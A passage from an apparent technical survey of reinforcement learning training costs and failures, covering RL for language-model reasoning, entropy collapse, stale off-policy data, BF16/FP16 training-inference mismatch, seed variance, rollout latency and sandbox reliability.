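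*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the narrowing. In its analysis, a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. Loss of variety can also halt learning, a problem known as entropy collapse. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yet 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the paper concludes that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

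The puzzles of Sun and colleagues are the clearest evidence on the other side, since the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving them all. A second exception comes from tool-using agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the original grew with $k$, the opposite of the result in mathematics. But the paper attributes the gain to a shift towards strategies the original model already had, mainly in how the agent used retrieved information.

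In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The method first finds the problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gives the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before reward training, and repeats this three times. The result is hard to interpret because Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can extend what a model solves. The search also requires up to 768 attempts per problem in each round, or 768,000 for a set of 1,000 problems.

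*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that training changes the model's choices at only a small fraction of tokens and teaches no new capability. But in the chain of 50 choices, raising the chance of getting each choice right from 0.5 to 0.9 raises pass@256 from practically zero to 73%, even though it adds no option that the policy lacked. Making individual steps more likely can therefore produce complete solutions that the original model would never have found in practice.

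The starting pass rate is useful for estimating cost, and an engineer can measure it before training by sampling the model. A result of zero is hard to use, though, because very different pass rates can produce it. If a problem's pass rate is one in a thousand, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time, and if it is $10^{-15}$, they will all fail practically every time. The first problem would yield a reward after about 1,000 attempts, while the second would need an easier version, a hint or partial credit.

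## Shifting data and unstable optimisation

Once a learner finds some rewards, each update changes the policy, and the new policy collects the data for the next update. Supervised learning has no such loop. If a bad update makes an image classifier worse, the next batch still comes from the same labelled photographs, so later updates can repair the damage. But a bad update to a StarPilot agent may make it crash its ship within seconds, and the next batch then covers only the start of the level.

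The loop can speed up learning, as it did in the chain of 50 choices, but it can also slow recovery from a bad update. In that chain, an update that lowers the chance of getting each choice right from 0.9 to 0.8 makes successes about 360 times as rare, so the learner has far fewer of them to learn from.

### Runaway value estimates

Temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning have another loop inside this one, because the target for each forecast includes another forecast from the same network. Suppose an episode has two states. The first always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and every reward is zero, so both values should be zero. The network's only parameter is $w$, and it forecasts $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. If $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the forecast for the first state is 1 but its target is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. Updating the forecast towards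 this target raises $w$, which also raises the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 100 of them $w$ is about 11,500.

This growth requires function approximation (here, the two states share a parameter), targets that include the network's own forecasts, and off-policy data (here, recordings that contain the first transition but not the second). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. If the policy collected its own data, it would visit the second state as often as the first, and the target there is the true value, zero. Alternating updates between the two states multiplies $w$ by about 0.66 per pair, so the error shrinks towards zero.

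DQN calculates its targets from a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes at intervals. This slows the growth but doesn't always stop it. In the example, if the network fits its targets fully between refreshes, $w$ still nearly doubles with each refresh.

Divergence appears in a training log as value estimates above the largest possible return, as in most of Abraham and colleagues' one-step runs on the giant maze. The estimates were still growing, so more updates would not have fixed those runs, but the penalties that Abraham and colleagues added required little extra computation.

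### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative. If an update pushes a unit's input below zero in every situation, its gradient is zero too, so it stops learning. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because the targets keep changing. As a StarPilot agent improves, it reaches new parts of the level and earns more points, so the network has to keep revising its forecasts.

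A related problem is over-fitting to early experience. Suppose a program stores every transition and, after each new one, trains on 32 drawn at random from the store. By the millionth time step, it has trained about 295 times on the 100th transition, which came from a policy that had barely been trained, but only about 22 times on the 500,000th.

Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions, then continued training as normal. The agent failed to recover even after hundreds of thousands of new transitions. Such a run has a flat learning curve, as does a run on a task that is too hard. An engineer can tell the two apart by training a fresh network on the stored data. If the fresh network learns, the data was adequate.

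Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network periodically and keep the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset and then recovered, and the agents ended up performing better on Atari games and simulated robots. A reset requires extra gradient updates but few extra time steps, so it is most attractive when experience is hard to collect. Some newer agents use layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they can't all drift below zero. Zheng and colleagues put it before every activation function in their game-playing networks, but they did not measure its effect separately.

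### One reward suppressing another

An agent can also learn one source of reward so well that it stops practising another. Schaul and colleagues named this *ray interference* in 2019. If an agent uses one skill in 99% of its episodes, learning the other takes about 100 times as many episodes, because only one in 100 gives it any practice.

Zheng and colleagues think this happened in Craftax. Agents earn rewards for defeating enemies and for entering a dungeon, whose entrance is in the middle of a mountain. Fighting is easier, so the agents learned it first. At $10^{14}$ FLOPs of training they could fight but rarely reached the dungeon. By $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs they had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting, because the first level doesn't require it. On every later level, the way down opens only after an agent kills eight enemies, so the agents needed the fighting skill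 they had dropped.

The total score can hide this, because gains on one reward offset losses on the other. Zheng and colleagues found it by plotting the success rate for each achievement separately, after noticing that a smaller network had temporarily overtaken a larger one. Their explanation fits those curves but remains a conjecture. They did not test a remedy or measure how much training the detour added, and they suggest that other algorithms might behave differently.

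### Policies that stop varying their answers

Language models trained with policy gradients have a problem similar to the loss of variety in experience. Each update makes successful answers more likely, so the model's choice of tokens becomes more predictable. Entropy, which also measures the information in a reward, measures how varied these choices are. In entropy collapse, it falls close to zero and the model gives nearly the same answer every time. If one answer has a probability of 99.9%, all eight attempts in a group will be identical 99.2% of the time, leaving GRPO with nothing to compare.

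Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, cites work by Cui and colleagues that identifies this exhaustion of entropy as a fundamental bottleneck. In that work, from 2025, performance $R$ followed a simple function of entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, performance is 47% at an entropy of 0.5, 58% at 0.1 and 60% at zero, so once entropy reaches 0.1, further training can add only 2 points. During training, entropy drops steeply at first and the score then flattens, even though the model still fails many problems.

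Part of the cause lies in *clipping*, the rule by which PPO and GRPO limit each update. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the update began, and let $A$ be the advantage. The program maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any $r$ outside the range with the nearest limit. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient is zero once $r$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, so the program stops making the token more likely. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once $r$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. This prevents a single batch from moving the policy too far, but the update no longer follows the true gradient.

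The resulting bias limits how much rare tokens can gain. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 90% to 100% in one batch, but from 1% to only about 1.2%. At that pace, the rare token takes 22 batches to reach 50%. Yu and colleagues' DAPO recipe raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which reduces this to 16 batches. This change raised their model's AIME score from 36% to 38%.

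Engineers also add an entropy bonus to the objective. In a preliminary search, Zheng and colleagues found that the best size for this bonus was the same at every compute budget they tried, so a small experiment was enough to set it for their games. A bonus that is too large is harmful because it rewards the policy for acting at random.

### Training on answers from an older policy

Policy gradients are supposed to use episodes from the current policy, but waiting for them leaves expensive hardware idle. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others last hours or days. Many systems therefore generate episodes and train at the same time (*asynchronously*). By the time a long answer is ready, the policy may have been updated several times. The number of these updates is the answer's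 *staleness*.

The standard correction is importance weighting. Suppose the old policy chose actions A and B equally often, and the current one would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. Weighting each recorded A by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ and each B by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ gives the right average for the current policy.

The weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become very large or very small. If each ratio differs from 1 by about 2% in a random direction, the weight of a 10,000-token answer typically varies by a factor of about 7 either way. A few answers then dominate the batch, which makes the update noisy.

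To control this noise, programs either cap the weights (truncation) or discard answers whose weight is above a limit (masking). Both bring back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. With a cap of 3, an answer that should have a weight of 10 has less than a third of its proper influence, and with masking at the same limit it has none. Weighting each token separately avoids the long product but ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed.

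The measured effect of staleness varies widely. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that admitting older answers slowed early learning. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained synchronously averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks. Existing methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower when answers were 16 updates old, and ordinary GRPO collapsed at 32 updates. The paper's method, which controls how gradients align, reached 53.7% at a staleness of 16 and remained stable at 32.

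*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops importance weights. The method's accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval between refreshes of the data-generating policy rose from 8 to 128 updates. The experiment used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that very stale data causes collapse only with particular algorithms.

*DORA* (2026) argues that mild staleness is harmless. In its logs of 365,120 answers, none more than three updates old, fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%. The difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more often stale. This shows that the stale answers were as accurate as the fresh ones, but not that the model learned as much from them.

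An engineer can also reduce staleness by training on answers sooner. GRPO can't use a finished answer until the rest of its group is done, and *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a method without this wait trained on fewer stale tokens.

Agents that learn a value function need a separate correction, because a value function trained on old episodes predicts the old policy's returns. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short correction stops before the final reward, while in a long one the product of ratios drifts exponentially. Its method corrects only the first part of the episode and uses the actual return for the rest. The method ran 2.46 times as fast per step as synchronous training and was stable with data 50 updates old. At that speed, asynchronous training saves time if it needs fewer than 2.46 times as many steps.

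### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Data can be off-policy even with no delay. Most systems generate text with a fast program such as vLLM, then use another program to recompute each token's probability and calculate the gradient. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers at different points and add them in different orders, so they can give the same token different probabilities. In Marek and Ryabinin's example of a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2 because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2.

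The disagreements are tiny for one token, but the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the training program overestimates every token's probability by 0.1%, then over 10,000 tokens the error grows to

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

Sampling biases the errors in one direction, because the generating program picks a token more often when it gives that token too high a probability. The tokens in its answers therefore tend to have lower probabilities in the training program. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured this gap in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found an average difference of 0.00065 in log-probability per token. At that rate, a typical 10,000-token answer is nearly 700 times less probable under the training program than under the generating program. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, they would mostly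 cancel, leaving a typical error of about 10%.

The mismatch also adds a push to the update that is unrelated to the reward. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50% in the training program, but the generating program picks token A 51% of the time. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the average update is still $0.51 \times 0.5 - 0.49 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, which makes A more likely. The system then copies the new parameters to the generating program, which again picks A too often, so the next update also makes A more likely.

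Marek and Ryabinin call this push *drift*. It explains why supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a different model. The source of that text is fixed, so the network settles once it matches the source, whereas in reinforcement learning the source changes with every update and the error accumulates. Comparing each answer with its group average reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

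One remedy calculates the drift at each token and subtracts it. In models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat importance weighting when the generating program used coarsely rounded numbers, and its advantage grew as the rounding became coarser.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that disagreement between the generating and training programs can ruin a run by itself. Using a 30-billion-parameter model, it compared vLLM with a generating program built to produce exactly the same probabilities as the training program. With vLLM, the training reward rose to 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255. With exact agreement, it kept improving and reached 0.753. Final scores on AIME 2024 problems were 6.7% with vLLM and 53.4% with exact agreement.

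Clipping can't prevent this, because its ratio compares two probabilities from the training program. The ratio is exactly 1 at the start of an update, however much the generating program's probabilities differ. In the zero-mismatch study, runs still failed when the denominator used the generating program's probabilities. Capping token weights and also rejecting some answers came close to the exact reference, but the researchers needed that reference to choose the limits well.

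### Number formats and other repairs

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training. BF16 covers a very wide range of numbers but has only 7 bits of precision, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. The older FP16 format has a narrower range but 10 bits of precision, so its next number above 1 is 1.00098.

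They tested both on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy on these. The table gives the best training accuracy. Where it gives two figures, they come from different training frameworks.

| Method | Format | Best accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
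| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked whole-answer weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The two corrected versions of GRPO need an extra pass through the network to compute their weights, which raises the cost of training by about 25%. Switching to FP16 took no extra time. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost vanished, so much of the apparent advantage of some algorithms was their greater tolerance of rounding errors. Training in BF16 while generating text in a 32-bit format also prevented collapse, but it made generation nearly three times slower.

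Follow-ups in 2026 support a weaker version of this result. In *Relax* (2026), FP16 reduced the disagreement 7.7-fold in a 4-billion-parameter model, and the reward became positive after about 15 steps, compared with 30 for BF16. The final rewards were nearly the same, so in that run BF16 delayed learning but did not prevent it.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that FP16 runs could collapse too. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300 in BF16, and most forms of importance weighting only postponed the failure. A learning rate ten times lower kept the disagreement small. Lowering the learning rate would not have this effect if fixed rounding errors were the only cause, so they argue that large updates move the network into regions where rounding matters more.

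In Zhang and colleagues' runs, answers had roughly tripled in length by around step 100, long before the collapse. They prove an upper bound on the gradient error that is proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. They used the lengthening of answers as a warning signal to set the learning rate schedule. The schedule keeps the full rate at first, then halves it at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times as long as answers took to lengthen. This stabilised training in both formats without the drawbacks of a low learning rate from the start.

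Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and the original learning rate, and changed only where the training program rounds. In four Qwen-family models, training collapsed every time with the standard set-up. Matching the generating program's rounding in just the step that encodes each token's position prevented collapse in all four, and increased the time for training computations by only 0.9% to 2.0%.

This repair removed only 3% to 22% of the measured disagreement in the three models Ke and colleagues analysed. The average size of the disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. Drift may explain this, since a small error that always pushes the same way can do more harm than a larger random one, but they did not test this explanation. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) similarly found that BF16 was stable enough once both programs used 32-bit numbers for the same small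 set of operations.

The problem returns when engineers use 8-bit numbers to generate text faster. In *Jet-RL* (2026), 8-bit generation with BF16 training matched an all-BF16 run for answers below 4,000 tokens but diverged from it at 8,000. Using 8-bit numbers for both generation and training narrows the gap, although *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that other sources of instability remain. A low-precision format can therefore pass a test on short answers but fail on the longer answers that the model learns to write.

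### When the cost has no finite value

Noise and poor credit assignment usually make learning slower, so a learner can compensate with more samples. More samples don't fix a collapse. In one of the two frameworks that Qi and colleagues used, BF16 GRPO peaked at 73%, and further training made it worse. The run reached 70% in a finite number of time steps, but its time-step complexity for a 75% target is infinite because it never got there. With FP16, the same problems take a finite number of time steps.

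Small changes to a setting can cause the same jump. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model trained stably when they halved the learning rate every 204 steps, but eventually collapsed when they halved it every 250. No smooth formula fitted to the stable runs would predict this. A prediction can even get the direction of the effect wrong. For example, a rule that lower learning rates need proportionally more steps would favour the higher learning rate, which never reaches the higher targets.

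A run can also look better or worse partway through training than it really is. In the GRPO experiment of the zero-mismatch study, the reward with vLLM fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. A standard measure of how far the policy had moved stayed nearly flat during the first decline. The researchers could tell that the decline was damage only because an otherwise identical run without the mismatch stayed at about 0.93.

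## Costs that a step count leaves out

A published step count usually describes one training run that worked. The project may also have included runs that collapsed, runs that tested other settings, and repeats to check that the result wasn't luck. Even for a single run, the count doesn't show how much time or money each step took.

### Luck between identical runs

A training program uses random numbers to set the network's initial parameters and to choose actions. The *seed* is the number that starts this random sequence, so running the same program with two seeds is like doing the same experiment twice. In reinforcement learning, a lucky early success changes the data that the policy collects next, so two runs can become very different.

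In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly in a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so a few of the splits will look significant by chance. But a researcher who runs only five seeds can't tell whether those five happened to score unusually well. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

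Programs that nominally run the same algorithm can also produce different results. With the same settings and two million time steps, TRPO averaged 1,939 points on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in a second codebase and 205 in a third. Two of the three programs would typically have missed a target of 1,000 points.

Settings matter just as much. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's network of two 64-unit layers with one of 400 and 300 units, PPO's score on another simulated robot fell from 2,790 to 61. They kept the other settings fixed and note that a larger network may need a different learning rate or clipping limit. The drop is therefore better evidence about the need for tuning than about the effect of network size.

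### The number of runs a comparison needs

Suppose the scores of two methods vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and one method is better by $\Delta$ on average. If a researcher averages $n$ runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\Delta = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

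$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a 10% gain when runs vary by 30% takes $2 \times 7.84 \times 0.09 / 0.01$, or about 141 runs per method. If each run takes ten million time steps, the whole comparison takes 2.8 billion. With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a 10% gain is only about 8%, and an 80% chance would require a gain of more than 50%.

Because $\Delta$ is squared, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the number needed to a quarter. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model stored in 4-bit numbers had about a third of the usual spread between runs, which reduced the number needed from 56 to six or seven.

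Recent studies of language models report very different spreads. Verma's runs typically varied by about 5 percentage points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated training runs for programming models of two sizes and found much less variation. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that uses tools on images, and the spread depended on which of two checkpoints training started from. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The table applies the formula to a gain of 2 percentage points, rounding up.

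| Study | Seeds | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | not given | 5 | 98 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7–1.0 | 2–4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion parameters | 3 | up to 0.5 | 1 |
| *PRIOR*, first checkpoint | 3 | 1.08 | 5 |
| *PRIOR*, second checkpoint | 3 | 0.19 | 1 |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | 0.8 | 3 |

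Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to about six times the measured one. Even with a small measured value of 0.5 points, the true value could be as high as 3.1, and detecting a 2-point gain would then take nearly 40 runs per method instead of one.

The results of supervised training don't always vary much less than those of reinforcement learning. In SD-Search, a comparison model trained on written examples had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, against 0.8 for the models trained with rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings, and the spread between those runs was larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe.

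Researchers can also underestimate how much results vary if they change only the seed and reuse the same training data. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined eight training seeds with three separately collected batches of attempts by the starting model. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the results. Most of the rest came from which attempts were in the batch, or from differences between runs that neither factor explained.

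### Small tests and selected results

A finished model's score also varies from test to test, because the model samples its answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

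When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under the same conditions, the gains from reinforcement learning were no larger than the chance variation in the starting model's scores. Models trained from an ordinary base model improved more clearly. They recommend averaging the scores from at least ten tests, which takes much less compute than ten training runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers, but it can't be used to predict how another training run would have turned out, and it doesn't make 30 questions representative of mathematics.

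Choosing the best result from a noisy set makes the problem worse. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a trivia test with about 36 questions but 55.6% on one with 500. The first score reflected both the checkpoint's ability and luck, and luck had less effect on the larger test.

The same thing happens when researchers select runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of their average, the best of five runs will beat the average by about 35%. A paper that compares its own best run with a rival's average run could report a large gain even if the two algorithms are identical. Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the best few of their runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several codebases included a search for the best seed.

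Reporting only successful runs hides the cost of the others, as well as the role of luck. If 40% of runs reach a target and each failed run uses all its allotted time steps, an engineer needs 2.5 runs on average to get one success. Tuning usually adds more runs. Testing 20 combinations of settings with three seeds each takes 60 runs, and five final runs with the best combination bring the total to 65. At ten million time steps per run, the project used 650 million steps, but a paper might report only the ten million from one run.

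Even careful researchers limit how much tuning they do. Hilton and colleagues found that the learning rate was by far their most important setting, and that its best value could change substantially with both network size and compute budget. For most tasks, though, they tuned it at one network size and used a rule to set it for the others. Ideally they would also have trained a separate network for each compute budget, with its own learning-rate schedule, but they considered this too expensive. They took snapshots from longer runs instead, which made their fitted exponents less certain.

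### Adding the cost of the environment

A count that includes every run still doesn't give the compute, because a step in a simple grid world may cost far less than a step in a detailed simulator. Hilton and colleagues include this difference by writing the cost of a run as proportional to

$$(N + N_e)\,E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network, and $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment, or time steps. $N_e$ is the compute needed to run the environment, expressed as the size of a network that would use the same amount per step. The table uses their hypothetical environment, with $N_e = 100{,}000$.

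| Network size $N$ | Cost per step, free environment | Cost per step, $N_e = 100{,}000$ | Environment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 9% |

If the environment is free, increasing the network from 1,000 to 10,000 parameters makes each step ten times as expensive. With the costly environment, the same increase adds only 9%, so the larger network is cheaper overall if it needs at least 8.2% fewer steps. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to train a network that is much cheaper to run than its environment, at least when training from scratch.

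When running the environment accounts for most of the cost, the total is roughly $N_e E$, which is proportional to the number of time steps. A step count is then a good measure of cost, and it is worth doing much more computation in the network to save steps. When the network accounts for most of the cost, an algorithm that halves the number of steps by using a network four times as large doubles the total.

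The formula is easiest to apply to money, because the costs of the environment and the network can be added together. Time is more complicated, because a computer can run many copies of the environment at once but may still have to wait for the slowest one.

### Waiting for a language model to finish

One reinforcement learning step for a language model has four phases. The model generates answers, a verifier grades them, the training program updates the parameters, and the system copies the new parameters to the machines that generate text. Supervised training needs only the update, because its examples already exist.

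Generation is usually the longest part of a step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that it took 49% of the average step in a workload with fairly short answers and 58% in one with longer reasoning. In *TAILROLL* (2026), it took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step, or 62%, when answers could be up to about 16,000 tokens long. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same limit, and more than 95% at limits of 32,000 tokens or more.

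A count of FLOPs would not predict this, because generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic by the rule of thumb used earlier for extra rollouts. Generation takes so long because a model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. During the update, the program can process all the tokens of an answer at once. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic during generation as the main limit on speed, and reports that generating one batch with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

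The longest answers cause much of the delay. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran almost to the limit of 32,768. If the program waits for the whole batch before updating, the machines that finish early sit idle. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Share of answers finished | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 seconds |
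| 90% | 22 seconds |
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 100% | about 88 seconds |

The last 1% of answers to finish took up almost two thirds of the generation time. Larger batches are more likely to contain a very long answer. If one answer in 100 is very long, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of including one, and a batch of 512 has a 99% chance. But larger batches can also mean fewer updates, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and so fewer waits.

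Engineers can shorten the wait by scheduling long answers better, cutting some off, or training the model while other answers are still being generated. These changes shorten the whole step by a smaller percentage than they shorten generation. For example, *TAILROLL*'s method cut generation time by 34% and the time for the whole step by 22%.

Faster steps don't necessarily reduce the total processor time, because a method that trains on older answers may need more steps. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found reported gains in both execution speed and learning efficiency for only 12. They recommend comparing the accelerator-hours (hours of processor time) that each method needs to reach the same quality, which would account for both speed and efficiency.

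### Failures in tools and sandboxes

A programming agent also has to run commands and edit files. Each attempt needs a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with the right code and software. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that provides these at Amazon. In two weeks it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. The agent works in one sandbox, and a second one tests the code it wrote.

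These sandboxes cost only an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors at list prices, so $N_e$ would be small in Hilton and colleagues' formula. Yet the program that updates the model spent 65–78% of its time waiting for data. To find out why, Yan and colleagues identified the episode that ended each wait and measured what happened in that episode.

| Activity | Share of step time |
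|---|---|
| Getting a sandbox for the agent | at most 0.9% |
| Getting a new sandbox for grading | 4.5–6.8% |
| Running one set of tests | 8–11% |
| Running two sets of tests | 38% |

In a sample of episodes, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action. So generation was probably the largest delay, and faster sandboxes could remove only a small part of the total delay. Preparing grading sandboxes in advance cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but multiplied the processor time reserved for sandboxes by 2.46. Training steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but with only three pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer.

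Failures can cost more than these routine delays, and they tend to come in bursts. In one group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of recorded attempts to start an agent obtained a sandbox. Twelve of the runs had outages and recorded every retry, while attempts in the other 27 succeeded 99.7% of the time, so an average failure rate would have been a poor guide to any of these runs.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training crashes that engineers first blamed on the algorithm and later traced to the environment. The disks on the sandbox machines were about 95% full at peak times, and the constant clean-up caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of all episodes. If timeouts strike at random and the program discards the 7% of episodes affected, it needs about 8% more episodes. If it counts them as failed attempts instead, every right answer has a 7% chance of receiving a reward of 0, and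 the earlier formula for verifier errors predicts 16% more samples. The true increase could be larger, because long episodes are more likely to time out, and training would then discourage long answers.

A working sandbox can still give the wrong reward. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions under different conditions, and 15 passed under some but failed under others. The result changed for 11 of those when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. Two tasks accepted an empty solution, so an agent that did nothing would have received full reward on them.

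Engineers who change the grading system may also need many runs to tell whether the change has made learning worse. Yan and colleagues compared an old and a new version in six pairs of 150-step runs. The new version's pass rate was 2.3 percentage points lower, a difference that was significant under one statistical test but not another. The new version changed several things at once, so even a clear difference would not have shown which change caused it.

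### Training on physical machines

A physical robot can collect data only as fast as it acts. At ten actions per second, it collects 36,000 time steps per hour, however fast the computer is. At that rate, the five million steps that Laidlaw and colleagues allowed for each game would take 139 hours, and one of Park and colleagues' billion-step datasets from a robot simulator would take more than three years. Several robots can share the work, but each one costs money and needs maintenance.

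A simulator restarts an episode instantly, but after a real robot's attempt, a person or another machine may have to put objects back in place. If an attempt lasts 10 seconds and the reset takes 20, the robot collects training data only a third of the time. An engineer can train a second policy to undo the work of the first, which saves labour but adds another task to learn.

Delays and limited sensors make each time step less informative. If a robot acts 20 times per second and there is a 0.2-second delay before its commands take effect, the effect of an action appears four steps later. A camera can't show what is behind an object, and a robot may have no sensor for the weight of what it is holding. The policy then needs recent actions and observations as input to estimate the current state, so bounds derived for a fully visible state no longer apply directly.

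Wear on a robot changes the task during training. As a gripper loses its texture or a joint loosens, the same command produces a different movement, so old recordings describe the robot less accurately. Importance weights can't correct for this because they account only for changes in the policy.

Safety limits also restrict exploration. Random actions were enough to reveal good moves in many of Laidlaw and colleagues' games, but random actions on a robot could break it or injure someone. Suppose one exploratory episode in 1,000 causes damage that takes a day to repair. If each episode takes 30 seconds, 1,000 episodes last about eight hours, so the robot is under repair roughly three quarters of the time. Limits on speed and force prevent some of this damage, but they may rule out actions the robot needs to learn.

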